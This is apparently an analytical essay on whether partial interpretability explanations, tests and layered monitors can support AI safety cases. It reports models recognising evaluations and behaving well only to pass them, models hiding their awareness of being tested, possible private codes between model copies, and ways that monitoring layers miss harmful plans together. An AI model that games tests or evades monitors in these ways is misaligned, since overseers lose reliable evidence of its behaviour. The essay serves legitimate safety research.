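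Refusal may come close. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, mention the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers can test this by removing the direction and checking whether the model complies with harmful requests. If the claim holds, a behaviour that seems to involve the entire network depends on something very simple. This would explain how the model refuses, but not show that every dangerous request activates the direction. The program's last line, by contrast, acts on every reply.

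Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend assessing safety without a mechanistic account. They favour measuring and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons, and report that this has made models more honest and harder to attack. Their recommendation makes sense only if some safety properties are simpler than the model. Their worry about edge cases applies to these measurements too, since a pattern that tracks honesty on familiar questions may not track it on unfamiliar ones.

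### What partial explanations can show

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a much more ambitious hope, a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while he thought even a small model might have a billion or more. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's features.

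Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed that only internal evidence could be reliable, because a deceptive model can give whatever answers people want to hear, but its internal computations would be harder to fake. He came to think this argument held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss features, there is no correct answer to check their results against, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. A search that finds no mechanism for deception, he argues, may therefore have missed one.

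Nanda advised researchers to treat interpretability as one layer of defence among several, none of which is highly reliable, rather than give up on it. He repeated this later in the year in the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and didn't expect anything else to do so either.

Nanda was more hopeful about using partial explanations to expose misalignment than to rule it out, and tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show why. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers had used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When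 they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

The researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model, but enough to undermine a reassuring test result. If the rate had stayed at zero, the experiment would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have been well behaved or the direction might have captured only part of its awareness of tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also warn that such interventions can have side effects, so these may account for some of the 8 per cent.

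Google DeepMind's team announced in a post that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems and judge its methods by how well they solved them. The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It had reduced their error at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. The acceptable error depends on the claim being made. An error of 10 per cent may be harmless in an explanation of why one file disappeared, but may invalidate a claim that no dangerous mechanism exists.

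By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was describing interpretability in terms similar to Nanda's, as one of several independent ways to seek safety. He argued that it is especially valuable because it could in principle show what a model would do in a situation that nobody can test. He compared this to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding a part that will fail next month. However, someone who has identified 3 per cent of a network's features could easily look in the wrong place, because they don't know what every part is for, as a watchmaker does.

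In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he conceded that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This is a particular problem for a patchwork, because a reviewer who reads twenty sound explanations needs to know how the developer chose them, and whether other attempts failed or turned up something worrying.

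Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed course as well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards other ways of describing what models do. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another was the need to investigate real incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Both companies' changes of plan suggest that safety cases will have to rely on partial explanations for some time, though neither proves that a complete account is impossible.

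### The requests that no explanation covers

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and its developer has explanations that cover 99.9 per cent of them, leaving 10,000 a day unexplained. If the model would do harm on 100 requests a day, and these were spread evenly, one of them would fall outside the explanations about every ten days. But all 100 could be among the 10,000, because researchers tend to explain common kinds of request first, since they have the most examples of them, and harm may come from something rarer, such as a disguised request for a weapon or a situation that nobody anticipated.

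The figure of 99.9 per cent also depends on what people ask. Suppose someone finds a kind of request that no explanation covers and that makes the model misbehave. If they send a million such requests in a day, coverage falls to about 91 per cent, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

Ordinary testing doesn't close this gap. If a developer tests 3,000 requests chosen at random and finds no failures, she can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day, and the limit holds only for requests like those she tested. Only about three of her tests would involve requests that no explanation covers. With three successes, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the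 failure rate on such requests is below about 63 per cent.

Tests and explanations can support a much stronger safety claim together than separately, provided the developer can tell which requests the explanations cover. She can then draw all 3,000 tests from the uncovered requests. If she finds no failures, the failure rate among those 10,000 uncovered requests a day is below about 0.1 per cent, or ten failures a day. If the explanations also establish that the model is safe on every request they cover, the limit for the whole service falls from 10,000 failures a day to ten, with no extra tests. Even explanations that leave gaps can show a developer where to test, which seems a better reason to build a patchwork than the coverage figure alone.

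This would work only if the explanations were extremely faithful. If they wrongly show the model to be safe on one covered request in 10,000, that adds about 1,000 failures a day, far more than the ten she has allowed for. She also has to assume that tomorrow's unusual requests will resemble today's, which is harder to justify than the same assumption about common requests.

### Restricting use to explained inputs

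A developer could let the model answer only the requests that an explanation covers. A gate in front of the model would check each request and send the uncovered ones to a person. At five minutes each, 10,000 uncovered requests a day would take about 830 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 100 people.

The gate would make mistakes too. If it let through 1 per cent of the uncovered requests, 100 a day would reach the model. If it also stopped 1 per cent of the covered ones, it would turn away almost 100,000 harmless requests, ten times the number it was meant to stop. A stricter gate would let through fewer uncovered requests but turn away more covered ones. The gate would also have to recognise unfamiliar combinations of familiar requests. One explanation may describe how the model translates recipes, and another how it refuses to give advice on explosives, but neither would necessarily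 hold for a request to translate a recipe for explosives.

Restriction limits a model even more when the model acts on its own. If a task takes 1,000 steps and each step independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being covered, only about 37 per cent of tasks will be covered from start to finish. Restriction works best when the developer controls what the model receives, as when a hospital uses it only to sort letters by department. For a general assistant, it would rule out many of the uses people want. Even where restriction works, passing the gate means only that an explanation applies to a request, so someone still has to establish that the explanation is right.

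A commenter on Nanda's post suggested restricting the model instead of its inputs. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of the model's workings, as opposed to 99.9 per cent of its requests, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. The idea is attractive because the explanation would become the system in use, so how closely it matched the original would no longer matter. Rudin similarly recommends using an interpretable model in place of a black box.

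Others in the discussion doubted it would work. One replied that published explanations accounted for more like 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. Another pointed out that the exact strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features could carry information nobody had understood, and that many pieces that make sense separately might combine into something harmful. The readable part may also be a much worse model, since even Anthropic's 18-layer model often gave a different answer once a transcoder replaced some of its layers. A readable system can still be dangerous, so its developer would have to make a separate case that it was safe.

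### Combining independent evidence

Nanda's layers of defence don't each need to be reliable, as long as they miss different things. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful plans, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of harmful plans will get past all three. But if there are 5 per cent that no check can detect, and the checks are independent on the rest, each check can still miss 10 per cent overall. Slightly more than 5 per cent of harmful plans will then get past all three, about fifty times as many as in the first case. A reviewer who knew only each check's miss rate couldn't tell the two cases apart.

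How the checks are arranged also matters. Nanda proposes using probes as a cheap first layer. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that probes were a "really boring technique" that worked. A more expensive check, such as another model reading the first one's written reasoning, then runs only when a probe raises an alarm. This saves money, but any harmful plan the probe misses never reaches the second check. If the probe catches 80 per cent of harmful plans and the second check catches 90 per cent of those that reach it, together they catch 72 per cent. If both examined every request, and their mistakes were independent, they would catch 98 per cent.

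Making a probe simpler does not necessarily widen its scope. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

Developers can estimate how often their checks miss the same faults by planting faults in a model and seeing which checks find them. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. If two checks tend to miss the same planted faults, developers should not count them as independent in a safety case.

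But training can make the checks fail together. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes every check, any harmful tendency that survives will be one that all the checks miss. Checks that were independent before the retraining may then miss the same problems, and earlier measurements of how much their failures overlapped would not reveal this.

### Explanations that only machines read

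Explanations have to be short because people read them. If a computer could check them, they could be as long and detailed as necessary, and simplicity would no longer limit faithfulness or scope. ARC pursues this idea with heuristic explanations, which estimate how a network will behave without proving it.

A heuristic explanation treats two quantities as unrelated unless it includes a reason to think otherwise, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a model does harm only when three internal signals are all high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. If the signals are unrelated, the model will do harm on about one input in a billion, and confirming that rate would take about three billion random tests. A proof that used only the three separate rates couldn't guarantee a rate of harm below one in 1,000, because all three signals might be high on the same inputs.

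The heuristic estimate is far more useful if it is right, but a new fact can overturn it. If someone discovers that all three signals respond to the word "override", the estimate might have to rise from one in a billion to nearly one in 1,000. Its reliability therefore depends on how thoroughly people searched for such connections, and no calculation can show that the search was complete.

ARC has also proposed a score for such explanations, called surprise accounting, which adds the length of an explanation to whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose a model gives safe answers in 1,000 tests and that, without an explanation, each answer was as likely to be unsafe as safe. The results then contain 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 200 bits to state and makes each safe answer 99 per cent likely leaves about 15 bits unexplained, for a total of about 215. Søgaard's formula also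 adds an explanation's size to its discrepancy from the network, but surprise accounting measures both in bits, so nobody has to choose how to weight them. An explanation a billion bits long could score well if it accounted for enough behaviour, even though no person could read it.

Machine checking would move the need for simplicity from the explanation to the claim it is supposed to establish, because people would still have to read that claim. A computer can check a proof that a model never outputs a 16-digit number, because that is easy to define exactly. It is much harder to define mathematically what it means not to deceive a user, and a flawless proof based on the wrong definition would offer no protection.

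AI systems can also describe a network's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to explain, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

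That check was important because the training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "a cautious tone" stands for something unrelated to caution. One test is to reword a description without changing its meaning. If the second copy can no longer rebuild the activation, it was relying on the exact words rather than what they mean to a person.

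*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly to activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal states. It argues that they may be useful, but that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". Usefulness might be enough for a safety case, since people relied on thermometers long before they understood heat. But people could check a thermometer against boiling water and melting ice. There are few such known cases for checking an activation oracle, and its accuracy on familiar activations may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

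Using AI readers also means trusting their labels. If they labelled a billion features and were right 99 per cent of the time, 10 million labels would be wrong. They may also share the weaknesses of the model they examine. Amodei makes a similar point about using AI systems to check one another, since companies train them with similar techniques that may fail in the same way. The risk seems greatest when the reader starts as a copy of the model it reads.

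Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their readers on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI investigators that used the readers' descriptions did better than those without them. This is good evidence that the descriptions help find planted problems, but much weaker evidence that they help find problems nobody planted.
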